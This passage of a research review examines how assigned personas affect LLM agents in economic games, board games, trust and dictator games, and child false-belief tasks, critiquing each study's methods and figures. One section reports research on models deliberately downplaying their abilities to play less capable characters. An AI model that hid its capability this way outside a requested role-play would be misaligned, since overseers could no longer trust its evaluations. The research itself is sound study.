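Polluting has the higher payoff in every row, and its worst result (9.5) is better than the best result from clean production (3.0). An industrialist who cares only about these payoffs does not need to predict what the other players will do, so the levels of reasoning in the guessing game do not apply here. If the self-interested action is also best for each of the other three players whatever the others do, the only equilibrium is for all four to choose it.

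Reaching an equilibrium is a demanding measure because all four agents must choose the right action. If each agent independently picked its best action 80% of the time, the group would reach an equilibrium in 0.8⁴ = 41% of games. If the activist always campaigned, the group would never reach one, even if the other three followed their payoffs perfectly.

### What personas and visible payoffs changed

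The next table gives the percentage of games that ended in an equilibrium. Each figure covers 60 games for the 12 economic scenarios and 205 games for the others.

| Payoffs favour | Model | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interest | Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
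| Self-interest | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Self-interest | Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Green | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Green | Mistral-7B | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Green | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Green | Qwen2.5-32B | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |

In the economic scenarios, the two Qwen models often reached an equilibrium, but only without personas and with the payoffs in view. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas override explicit incentives and that strategic reasoning requires both removing personas and showing the payoffs. The evidence supports this at most for Qwen. Llama and Mistral never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios under any condition, so personas cannot explain their failure. Manoranjan and Gaikwad also attribute 12 zero results in 16 experiments to personas, but only eight of those experiments used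 personas, and five of the zeros came from agents without one.

The green scenarios are a more serious problem for this conclusion. An agent that has learned to follow its payoffs should do well there too, since green actions now have the highest payoffs. Yet without personas, showing the payoffs cut Qwen2.5-32B's equilibrium rate in these scenarios from 96.1% to 16.6%. With personas, the rate fell only from 89.3% to 74.6%. Across all 53 scenarios, the condition that supposedly made Qwen2.5-32B a strategic reasoner produced an equilibrium in 33% of games, compared with 69% with personas and hidden payoffs. The model may have favoured self-interested actions whatever the table contained, or it may have misread tables with 16 rows. Either explanation would weaken the 90% figure as evidence of strategic reasoning.

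There is also some doubt about which outcome the Qwen agents reached. According to the appendix, no economic game in any condition, including the 54 that make up the 90%, ended with all four players choosing the self-interested action. Either the labelling went wrong or the equilibria were some other combination of actions. A later table, however, counts every equilibrium in the 12 economic scenarios as the self-interested outcome. The 90% is therefore best understood as the rate of reaching some equilibrium.

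The outcome counts also weaken the claim that agents with personas disregarded their payoffs. When payoffs were hidden in the economic scenarios, all four Llama agents chose green in 45% of games with personas and in 27% without them. For Mistral, the figures were 58% and 22%. The personas evidently strengthened a tendency to choose green that these models already had. Once the payoffs were visible, all four agents never chose green together, with or without personas, so at least one agent in each group that had done so must have changed its action.

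The persona groups that saw their payoffs thus split, with some agents choosing green and others not. In one published transcript, an industrialist with a persona and visible payoffs decides to pollute, which fits both its payoffs and its role. If the activist in the same game campaigns, the group scores zero, even though perhaps only one agent in four has put its role before its payoffs.

The conference version of the study, *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), is a little more careful and describes the two changes as "near-necessary". It also distinguishes three patterns. Qwen adapts to the framing, Mistral's play is disrupted but does not reach the self-interested equilibrium, and Llama's hardly changes. These patterns fit the figures better than a general rule about personas does.

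### Different preferences or failed reasoning

In game theory, payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about. If a persona gives an agent something else to care about, the payoff table no longer describes the agent's whole goal, and an equilibrium calculated from it is for a different game from the one the agent is playing. The word "override" is therefore misleading, because it implies that the payoff was the agent's correct goal and that the persona pulled the agent away from it.

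Suppose the industrialist in the debt crisis values clean production for its own sake as much as *w* points. It should produce cleanly whenever *w* is larger than the gain from polluting. If *w* is below 6.5, it should always pollute, and if *w* is above 15.5, it never should. If *w* is 9, it should produce cleanly only when the government regulates and citizens buy green, because polluting then gains at most 8.5 points. This industrialist has to anticipate what the government and the citizens will do, while one interested only in profit does not. It would be reasoning more strategically, but the study's measure would count its clean choice as a failure.

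This defence works well for the activist. Anyone who assigns that role presumably wants the agent to care about the climate. An agent that goes quiet during a debt crisis because silence has a higher payoff would be a poor simulation of a climate campaigner.

It works badly for the industrialist, whose persona prefers profit. In one transcript with hidden payoffs, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist faces a collapsing economy and suspended enforcement of regulations. It acknowledges that polluting pays more in the short term, but chooses clean production because of "long-term consequences and ethical considerations". The persona mentions scandals and future regulation, but someone who puts profit first would be unlikely to make this choice. The model's general inclination towards sustainable answers more likely explains it than the assigned identity does. In another scenario, a trade embargo makes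 clean production physically impossible, so no preference could justify an industrialist who chose it.

In FAIRGAME, agents given a selfish persona apparently did badly even by selfish standards. In its second game, two players earn nothing unless they choose the same option. One option pays the first player 10 and the second 7, and the other reverses this. If *q* is the chance that the partner gives way, insisting on one's favourite earns 10*q* on average and giving way earns 7(1 − *q*). A purely selfish player should therefore give way whenever *q* is below 7/17, or about 41%. Yet Buscemi and colleagues found that selfish agents coordinated much less and earned little. If both kept insisting, they were acting stubborn and losing points that a selfish player would want.

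Changing the stakes also tests the preference account. Suppose an agent values cooperating at a fixed 3 points, in a single round where defecting gains 2 to 4 points. If all payoffs are divided by ten, defecting gains at most 0.4 points, so the agent should cooperate. If they are multiplied by ten, defecting gains at least 20 points, so the agent should defect. Huynh and colleagues rescaled a prisoner's dilemma this way, with a mix of cooperative and selfish agents. Mistral Large defected more at higher stakes, but GPT-4o became more selfish as the stakes shrank, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear pattern. Stable preferences supplied by the persona would explain Mistral's play but not GPT-4o's.

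Manoranjan and Gaikwad could reasonably reply that they instructed agents in the visible-payoff condition to identify a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that stayed in character instead was not following instructions. Someone who builds a policy simulation may also assume that the payoffs drive the agents. A persona that adds unnoticed goals would then give misleading results, even if the agents reasoned sensibly. These are good reasons to check what a role does before relying on it, but they concern control over the agents, not their ability to reason.

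### An uneven baseline and twelve scenarios

For agents without personas, the experiment replaced the short biography with a short instruction in game theory. These agents were described as "a player in a strategic game" and instructed to choose the best response to the others' expected actions. The prompt template still opened with the agent's name, and the actions kept labels such as "POLLUTE" and "CLEAN". Part of the rise from 0% to 90% may be due to the added instruction. Separating its effect from that of the persona would require also testing agents with both and agents with neither.

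The same difficulty affects the study's analysis of the agents' written explanations. Without personas and with payoffs shown, 99.7% of Qwen2.5-32B's explanations contained game-theoretic terms, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad interpret as a complete shift in reasoning. But the prompt itself used the words "payoff" and "Nash equilibrium". Llama and Mistral also used such terms often in that condition, yet reached no equilibrium in the economic scenarios.

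One variant of the prompt, which keeps the persona but adds that payoffs should guide the final choice, could have helped explain the original result. If agents given this variant had followed their payoffs, the original result would have come from an ambiguous prompt that one added sentence could fix. If they had not, the case that a role overrides incentives would be much stronger. Manoranjan and Gaikwad print the wording but report no separate result for it. Across seven wordings of the personas, they found an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes per scenario, where 1 would mean that the wording made no difference. The original figures therefore depend to some extent on how the researchers phrased each role.

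Only 12 scenarios put self-interest and green values in conflict, and five repeats of a scenario at a low temperature are close to copies of one another. The change in Qwen2.5-32B is still too large to be chance, since 54 equilibria in 60 games must come from at least 11 of the 12 scenarios. The zeros are less informative because, if each scenario counts as one observation, zero out of 12 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%.

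All four models are also far weaker than the leading models of 2026. A small model that sees 16 rows of payoffs may choose badly because it can't work out the best action, or because its role matters more to its choice. Researchers could separate these cases by asking each agent, in character, to name the action with its highest payoff before it decides. If an activist correctly names "wait" and then campaigns, it has understood the game and is pursuing another goal. If it names the wrong action, it has made a mistake that may be unrelated to its persona.

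## When a persona changes what an agent says but not what it does

Some agents describe themselves and explain their choices in character, but play much as they would have without the persona. Licato, Steinle and Hollis looked for this gap in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (December 2025), using PERIL, a board game that closely resembles Risk. Personas affected skill in the expected direction mainly when a questionnaire linked the persona to the play. It is less clear whether the personas or the questionnaire caused the effect.

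### Fifty personas in a game of conquest

In PERIL, players place units on a map, attack neighbouring regions and redeploy, and whoever occupies every region wins. Before the game, each language model gave every tactic on a list a weight from 0 to 100, with 5 as the default. One tactic was to attack when the attackers outnumbered the defenders at least two to one. During the game, the software listed the legal moves, scored each one by the tactics it matched, and drew one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. The models never chose a move themselves, so the experiment tests whether a persona changes a plan that the agent makes in advance and can't revise.

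The personas came from Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short synthetic descriptions. Licato and colleagues drew 175,000 of them at random and had GPT-4o-mini rate each on five features, including strategic thinking, military experience and willingness to take risks. An algorithm then picked 50 personas whose ratings varied as much as possible. This variation makes an effect easier to detect, but correlations in this group will probably be larger than in an ordinary sample of personas.

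GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3 8B and Mistral Small turned the personas into weights. In the direct method, the prompt included the rules and the tactics, and the model set the weights itself, in character. In the questionnaire method, the prompt left out the tactics, and the model only rated how true first-person statements were of its character. A fixed key then converted the ratings into weights. A GPT-4 model drafted the statements, and the researchers edited them.

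One statement reads "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." An answer of "very true" adds 2 points to five tactics, among them placing units where there is no enemy next door. It also takes 2 points from five opposite tactics, such as placing units beside an enemy. A milder "somewhat true" counts for 1 point, and the two "false" answers reverse the signs. The software divides each tactic's total by the highest total it could have reached, which gives a score *r* between −1 and 1. The weight is then

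5 + 47.5 × *r* if *r* is positive, and 5 + 0.1 × *r* if it is not.

Suppose that after all the statements a persona has a score of 0.5 for placing units in safe regions and −0.5 for placing them beside an enemy, which gives weights of 28.75 and 4.95. A player choosing between one region of each kind, with no other tactic applying, picks the safe one 85% of the time, compared with 50% under the default weights. The formula hardly lowers the weight of a rejected tactic, possibly because of a misprint, but raising the weight of the favoured tactic is enough to change the play.

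### Skill, ratings and a puzzling reversal

For each method, the 50 players competed in two tournaments of 1,225 two-player games with random pairings. Licato and colleagues measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. These are the correlations between a player's skill and its persona's rating as a strategic thinker. The researchers generated the weights twice for every model except GPT-4o, so the other models have four values for each method.

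| Model | With the questionnaire | Weights set directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 and 0.40 | 0.08 and 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.09 to 0.35 |
| Mistral Small | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.21 to 0.39 | −0.06 to 0.11 |

With 50 players, a correlation needs to be about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. GPT-4o's correlations are well above that with the questionnaire and close to zero without it. Military experience showed the same pattern, while GPT-4o personas rated as risk-takers did no better or worse under either method. The top five personas in GPT-4o's first questionnaire tournament included a geopolitical strategist and a retired CIA officer, but also a person with a fear of throwing things away.

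Licato and colleagues conclude that a persona prompt alone may change the style of a model's text without substantially changing its decisions. One of their results is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. When they compared GPT-4o's two tournaments for each method, the rankings of the directly weighted players had a correlation of 0.524, against only 0.278 for the questionnaire players. If the direct method had produced 50 nearly identical players, their rankings should have depended mostly on luck, with little correlation between tournaments.

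The highest correlation that can be expected between a fixed feature of the players and a ranking of their skill is roughly the square root of the correlation between two such rankings. For the questionnaire, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.278, which means that much of each was chance and the limit is about 0.53. Strategic thinking correlated with them at 0.49 and 0.40, so it accounts for most of the skill differences that the questionnaire reliably produced. For the direct method, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.524, which puts the limit at about 0.72, but strategic thinking correlated with them at only 0.08 and 0.05. The directly weighted players differed in skill, but the differences had almost nothing to do with how strategic their characters were.

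That does not show that the personas caused those differences. GPT-4o apparently set each persona's weights only once, so both tournaments used the same numbers. A genealogist who got good weights by chance would have done well twice. To test whether the persona mattered, GPT-4o would have to set the weights again, and the researchers would have to check whether the same characters came out ahead. With groups of 50, the gap between 0.524 and 0.278 could also be due to chance.

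### How much the answer key contributes

The questionnaire method has three steps. The model answers questions in character, a key converts its answers into tactics, and the agent wins or loses games using those tactics. The persona prompt is used only in the first step. The people who wrote the key had already decided which tactics follow from each attitude, such as how someone who likes quiet regions would use an army.

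Their decisions affect who wins. Six of the ten tactics linked to the statement about peripheral regions concern whether a neighbouring region belongs to the player with the most or the fewest regions, units or zones. With a single opponent, these tactics can't direct a player towards one rival over another. Licato and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tactics only produce visibly different play with more than two players. The other four tactics include the choice between safe regions and the front. Units in a safe region can't attack or defend until the player moves them, so a character that agrees with the statement is probably at a disadvantage. If strategists tend to disagree with such statements, the key gives them an advantage.

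The correlation of 0.49 is good evidence that GPT-4o answers a questionnaire differently as a strategist than as a genealogist, and that the key links those answers to better tactics. It is weak evidence that playing a strategist would make GPT-4o choose better tactics, since the direct method, in which GPT-4o chose tactics in persona, showed almost no relationship. Shuffling the links between statements and tactics, or having people who have never seen the game write a second key, would test how much the key contributes. Licato and colleagues report neither test.

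The researchers argue that the questionnaire gives more coherent plans because opposite tactics should receive opposite weights. The scoring key builds this in by adding points to one tactic and subtracting them from its opposite. For GPT-4o, the questionnaire separated opposites more strongly than the direct method in 14 of 15 pairs. In the other three models, however, the direct method separated them more strongly in 41 of 45 comparisons, so adding a questionnaire does not reliably make role-play more coherent.

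### What role-playing agents predict and what they send

PERIL compares a character's description with its success. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares what a model states about a kind of person with what it does when playing one. It uses the trust game, in which the first player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending money is a sign of trust because the second player may keep everything.

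The agents were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, each playing 50 personas with attributes such as age, education, political views and randomly assigned personality traits. The prompt included an instruction to base the action on the profile. Separately, Mannekote and colleagues asked each model to rank the values of an attribute by their effect on trust, for instance which age groups would be most trusting. They then compared that ranking with the average amounts that the same model's personas sent. The rankings are the models' "stated beliefs" about how people with a certain trait behave, which are different from an agent's belief about its opponent.

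A correlation of 1 means the stated order and the order in play were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. The table gives the median for nine attributes.

| What the researchers asked about | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in general, game not mentioned | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Trust in general, after the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, after the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

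Explaining the game first did not make the models' statements match their play any better. Mannekote and colleagues write that asking about dollars produced more accurate rankings, but it did so only for Gemma, and only slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement disappeared. The medians are also crude, because an attribute with two values, such as being a US citizen or not, can only score 1 or −1, and random guessing would be right half the time.

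Education is the most interesting attribute for strategic play. Across three models and three ways of asking, all nine correlations between the stated order and the actual order were negative, ranging from −0.10 to −0.60. For openness to experience, a personality trait, the correlation was 1.00 all nine times. The models seem to apply an explicit personality trait more predictably than a degree.

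The size of the effects also differed between the models' predictions and their play. For each attribute, Mannekote and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in the amounts it explained. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the share for openness was about 55 percentage points away from the share in actual play. When the researchers asked only about trust, the difference was at most 13 points. When asked about money, the models mostly overstated a trait's influence, so someone who interviewed the model before a simulation would expect much larger differences between characters than the simulation would produce.

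Adding a model's own stated beliefs to the role-play prompt raised the correlation between those beliefs and its play from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.50 to 0.80 for the 70B model, but reduced it from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, the correlation between the supplied ranking and the play was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Llama thus followed its own beliefs but not the altered ones. A researcher who wants to simulate a population in which, say, older people are more trusting can't rely on writing that belief into the prompt.

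In a final test, each model predicted how much money a particular character would send over six rounds to a partner who always returned $1, $3 or $5. Most predictions became less accurate in later rounds. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length might apply their stated beliefs more consistently, but they did not test any such models.

### Descriptions that hardly vary

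Newer models describe an assigned character very consistently. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Each agent wrote about a typical workday and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the workday texts on the same scale without seeing the persona. On a sample of 20 texts, the three models' average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

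| Profile | Agent's own score | Observers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| No persona | 14.7 | 2.2 |

Across 3,473 runs, the persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the agents' own scores and 89.5% in the observers' scores. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt accounted for very little. These percentages depend on how far apart the profiles are. For the moderate and high profiles alone, the published averages and standard deviations imply that the persona explains about 71% of the variance in the agents' own scores and only 31% in the observers'. Most personas in strategic experiments are much more alike than a person with almost no symptoms and one with severe symptoms.

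The bottom row of the table is a small example of models saying one thing and doing another without any persona. They rated themselves as having fairly pronounced symptoms, but observers found almost none in the workdays the models wrote about.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also had the agents talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner. Agents given the high profile kept rating themselves at about 28, while the observers' scores fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 at the end. The observers' scores fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The character may have faded, but the conversation may also have moved on to topics where symptoms don't come up, or the observers may have judged longer texts differently. The agents' questionnaire answers alone would have shown no change, which matters for repeated games in which researchers check the persona by asking the agent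 about itself.

### How a steady character can leave the move unchanged

The agents in *Stable Personas* did not have to make decisions in a game, which requires more than describing a persona. An ADHD questionnaire asks about the same symptoms that the persona prompt lists, so an agent can answer it by restating the prompt. For a trait to affect a move, the agent has to work out what the trait implies for the situation, weigh that against the instructions and the payoffs, and choose the matching action. The profile usually contains no guidance on any of this, or on specific choices such as how many armies to leave on a border.

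Many games also have only a few possible moves, so a real change in attitude may be too small to change an agent's move. In the game of solo and shared projects, an agent should share only if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to do so. If a persona raises this estimate from 30% to 70%, the agent has become much more trusting but should still work solo, so its move is consistent with what it says. The guessing game reveals such changes better because a player can adjust its number by a single point.

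When a persona leaves an agent's move unchanged, researchers therefore also need to measure the agent's stated estimate of its partner. If the estimate has changed but remains below 75%, the persona had an effect that the game was too coarse to show. If the estimate has risen to 90% and the agent still works alone, the agent is not acting on what it states.

### Information that does not reach the move

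In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this second kind of failure in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, without using personas. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate hidden facts about a game from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from its input before it produces a word. In repeated games with two actions, for example, the probe estimated how often an opponent would choose each action. In four of five tests, the probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked directly.

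Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the best response to the probe's estimate, which would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of the repeated games. Llama's own choices covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play. The models would also have done better by acting on the estimates they stated in words. They had usable information about the opponent in both their activations and their answers, but did not use it well when choosing.

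The 95% figure probably overstates how much of the trouble lies in using beliefs. In the paper's example prompt, action B earns more than action A whatever the opponent does, so choosing the best response requires no belief about the opponent. If all payoffs are random and independent, one action is always better in half of all games with two actions. In those games, a calculator that always picks the better action will beat a model that sometimes picks the worse one, even if the calculator's estimate of the opponent is useless. A probe trained only on the visible history of moves was also almost as good at estimating the opponent's strategy, since that mostly requires counting. The models also had to answer with a single letter, and they favoured certain letters.

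Sobotka and colleagues found more direct evidence by shifting the model's activations towards a different belief about its opponent. In about 70% of the repeated games, the model's choices moved towards those it would make against an opponent who fit that belief, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in a simplified poker game, the result was at chance. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the choices much more but did not reliably improve them. A persona that changes what a model represents about its opponents may well have a similarly weak influence on its moves, though nobody has run this experiment with personas.

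### Changing a trait without changing the prompt

Experiments with the dictator game, where one player alone decides how much money to give away, suggest that a trait can strongly affect choices when researchers apply enough pressure.

Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpolative Decoding*, intervened at the point where the model picks its next word. They ran it with two opposed character descriptions, one very honest and humble and the other the reverse, and combined the two sets of word scores:

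score = *A* + λ × (*A* − *B*),

where *A* and *B* are the scores under the two descriptions and λ (lambda) is a number the researcher chooses. The model had $100 to share with a coworker. The amount it gave had a correlation of 0.74 with λ for honesty and humility, 0.49 for agreeableness and −0.03 for emotionality. The last result is a useful check, because it shows that the method does not raise giving whatever the trait.

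In Yeh and colleagues' formula, λ = 0 gives the first description alone and λ = −1 gives the second, so only values between −1 and 0 mix the two. They present the method as a way to reach points between two extremes, but their dictator experiment used values from −30 to 30 in steps of ten, which exaggerate the contrast far beyond either prompt. The honest persona was also described as never taking advantage of others, which comes close to telling the model what to do with the money.

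Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, changed the activations of Qwen2.5-7B instead. They had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under altruistic and selfish instructions, then subtracted its average activations for the selfish answers from its average activations for the altruistic ones. The difference is a direction in the model's activations that represents altruism. Adding three times this difference while the model played the dictator game raised its average gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. The model also went from almost never using the word "kind" to using it about once per answer.

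Subtracting the same direction had much less effect, and large subtractions even raised some offers. Selfish instructions in the prompt also had little effect, and ratings and activations stayed close to those without any instruction. One explanation is that the model was already fairly selfish in these games, so a selfish persona had little room to make it more selfish.

Sun and Zhang built a direction for forgiveness in the same way and tested it in games where the other player had earlier betrayed the model's trust. As they added more of it, the model's answers sounded more forgiving to GPT-4.1 mini, which served as judge, but the model sent less money. An evaluation based only on the explanations would therefore have counted the change as a success. The modified model's answers described rebuilding confidence through small, careful steps and settled on about $30, whereas the unmodified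 model's answers tended to express sympathy for the other player and mention the benefits of investing.

Gender and age are harder to study in this way than altruism. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (first posted in 2025), Ma (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play 1,000 dictator games with personas that varied only in gender and age. The prompt also varied whether the player could take money as well as give it, and whether the two players would meet later. The model worked out the final amounts correctly in only 571 games, and in those it gave half (65%) or nothing (35%).

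Ma subtracted the average activations for male personas from those for female ones and removed what overlapped with the other variables. Ma then kept only the part that pointed along a "decision direction", the difference in activations between games in which the model gave $10 and games in which it gave nothing. Adding this part back in different amounts substantially changed how gender related to the model's decisions. But this procedure yields a multiple of the decision direction for any variable, so an injection labelled "gender" and one labelled "age" differ only in strength and sign. The method therefore shows that pushing a model towards giving makes it give, but does not establish that the model's idea of a woman or a man influences the gift.

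*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper on ten open models, compares these interventions with ordinary persona prompts. It used 60 detailed personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia with "Southern charm". Changing the activations, or disguising the game as a currency exchange, reliably moved the models towards keeping the money. The personas had a more limited effect, which was weaker and less reliable in newer models. This is consistent with the large effects that Phelps and Russell found with altruistic and selfish characters, because a secretary's biography gives no instruction about sharing. A model that ignores it when dividing money may be behaving sensibly.

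Cook and colleagues also found that models advised one thing and did another even without an assigned biography. When they asked Mistral Small 3.1 to advise the player who divides the money, it recommended giving away about 1%. When they asked it to be that player, it gave away about 44%. Llama 4 Scout recommended 1% and gave 45%. Both models could evidently state the most profitable choice, but they didn't make it when they were the player. A researcher who checks an agent's understanding by asking it for advice would therefore learn little about how it will play.

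Sun and Zhang's work may also offer a way to separate an agent's aims from its beliefs about others. They built a second set of directions from cases where the model expected others to be altruistic or forgiving. Adding these directions had a larger effect on the model's predictions of another player's actions than adding the directions for its own altruism or forgiveness, so the two sets are at least partly distinct inside the model. They measured only the predictions, so it remains open whether a model that expects more generosity from others would then choose differently itself.

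## Personas less capable than the model

An agent playing a selfish or generous character can use all of the model's knowledge, but one playing a child, a beginner or someone with little schooling has to reason worse than the model can. Pan and colleagues had an agent play a seven-year-old in the guessing game and concluded that it did not behave like one.

### Two children in the guessing game

The agent playing the seven-year-old first calculates that two thirds of 100 is 66.67, so the answer should be lower than that. Other players may see this too, so it takes two thirds again and gets 44.44. Since they might also get that far, it decides to go lower still. It notes only after these steps that seven-year-olds don't usually calculate exactly, and it picks 40 because a child might like a round number.

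Emily, the ten-year-old from the education experiment who named 30, sounds much more like a child. Her agent calls two thirds of 50 "a little tricky" and gets 32 by doubling 16. But it mentions in brackets that a third of 50 is 16 and 2/3, so it had the correct value and did not use it.

Counting from 50, with each step multiplying by two thirds, Emily's 30 is 1.3 steps and the younger child's 40 is only 0.6. Their written reasoning suggests the opposite order, because the younger child's agent took two thirds twice and Emily's took it once. The younger child's number is higher because its agent started from 100, the highest possible guess, instead of a likely average. The agent assumed that everyone would choose evenly between 0 and 66.67, which would make the average 33.3 and the target 22.2. Its mistake may have nothing to do with playing a child, since GPT-4's median guess without a persona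 was also 44.4, which is two thirds of two thirds of 100.

The two answers differ in style and in arithmetic, but not much in strategy:

| | Seven-year-old | Emily, ten |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Formal, with headed steps | Hesitant, with simple words |
| Arithmetic | Correct to two decimal places | 32 instead of 33.3 |
| Strategy | Predicts the others' numbers and goes lower | Predicts the others' numbers and goes lower |

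A childlike strategy might be to name a favourite number without considering the other players. Neither agent did this, although both were told in the prompt to follow their character strictly. They were also told to think step by step, which may have worked against the role. These are only two transcripts, and Pan and colleagues do not name the model behind them, but they show why sounding like the character is poor evidence that an agent's reasoning is limited.

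### Younger characters in a task without words

Limiting an agent's answers to a single digit is one way to rule out effects of writing style. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) did this with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. The prompt began "If you were a", followed by a persona such as a four-year-old. The model then played a two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. It had ten turns to earn as much as possible, saw the results of its earlier choices, and could answer only "1" or "2". For each age, it played 2,000 games with each of six wordings.

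A good player has to balance exploitation, which means using the machine that looks better, against exploration, which means trying the one it knows less about. Salewski and colleagues estimated both tendencies with the formula

probability of choosing machine 1 = Φ(β₁ × V + β₂ × RU).

V is how much better machine 1 looks than machine 2, RU is how much more uncertain its payoff is, and Φ turns their weighted sum into the probability of choosing machine 1. If machine 1 looks better by 2 points but machine 2 is more uncertain by 3, then V = 2 and RU = −3. A player with weights of 0.5 on value and 0.1 on uncertainty chooses machine 1 about 76% of the time. With weights of 0.3 on each, the player chooses it only 38% of the time, because machine 2's greater uncertainty now outweighs machine 1's higher apparent value.

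Average earnings rose with the character's age from two to 20, then showed no significant change up to 60. Over the same range of two to 20, older characters also explored slightly less and exploited slightly more, which Salewski and colleagues compare with research on real children. Added randomness alone would pull the weights on both uncertainty (exploration) and expected reward (exploitation) towards zero, so if the weight on uncertainty was positive to begin with, the younger characters were not simply choosing more randomly.

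This is fairly good evidence that a stated age can make a model play worse as well as sound younger. But the game has no opponent, and Vicuna-13B was a weak model even in 2023, so it had to hide much less of its ability to play a weaker persona than a current model would.

### Correct answers in a small child's voice

To anticipate other players, a child has to understand that people can believe different things. Psychologists test this with false-belief tasks. In one of them, Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is out, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child then has to say where Maxi will look. The correct answer is the cupboard, because Maxi does not know that it was moved.

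Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. They used this task and another in which a sweet box turns out to contain pencils. One type of prompt stated only the child's age. Another first asked the model to explain, as an expert, how children's understanding develops. A third gave no age but opened with about 100 lines of a real conversation with a child.

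Both models' answers generally became more accurate as the character got older, and overall GPT-4 followed the development of real children more closely. Under some conditions, though, GPT-4 was too accurate, and in the chocolate task it gave a high proportion of correct answers even when playing a one-year-old. By contrast, both models used longer and more complex language for older characters under every type of prompt. In one conversation, the simulated child correctly answers the question about Maxi in baby talk, with "Cup-cup! Choco!"

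In another transcript, a model playing a two-year-old tries to give a wrong answer but gives the right one. It answers "Cupboard!", and a note explains that a child of this age would not yet understand Maxi's false belief and would therefore say the cupboard. In fact, a child who did not understand the belief would say the drawer. Playing a novice well takes some skill, because the model has to work out which wrong answer follows from the missing knowledge.

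Milička and colleagues conclude that models can downplay their abilities. Their results support this, but the best prompt differed between the two models. GPT-4's simulations were best when it had first explained child development. With that prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy did not follow the expected pattern with age, and its simulations were most faithful with the other two types of prompt. The accuracy figures leave out replies that did not answer the question, which GPT-4 rarely gave except when playing a one-year-old. Its youngest characters may therefore have been somewhat more realistic than their scores suggest.

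### Simulated people who know too much

Models can be too accurate even when the character is an ordinary adult. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) asked OpenAI models to complete records of people answering ten general-knowledge questions. Each record identified the person only by title and surname, such as Ms. Huang, and stated that the person could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The researchers used 1,500 such names.

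The researchers could compare the results for five of the questions with those of 52 real people. The table gives the median answers for four of these questions, with the interquartile range in brackets. Text-ada-001 was the smallest model, and text-davinci-003 was a large one released in late 2022.

| Question | Correct answer | People | text-ada-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 206 | 190 (108) | 10 (21) | 206 (0) |
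| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 163 (107) | 660 (0) |
| Days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 10 (3) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 10 (10) | 343 (0) |

On every question, at least half of the people simulated by text-davinci-003 gave exactly the right answer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 produced the same pattern on the questions that real people had answered. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". Real people's median answer for the speed of sound was close to the truth, so the simulation's main fault on that question was the lack of variety in its answers. The smallest model was no better a substitute for real people, because its errors did not resemble theirs.

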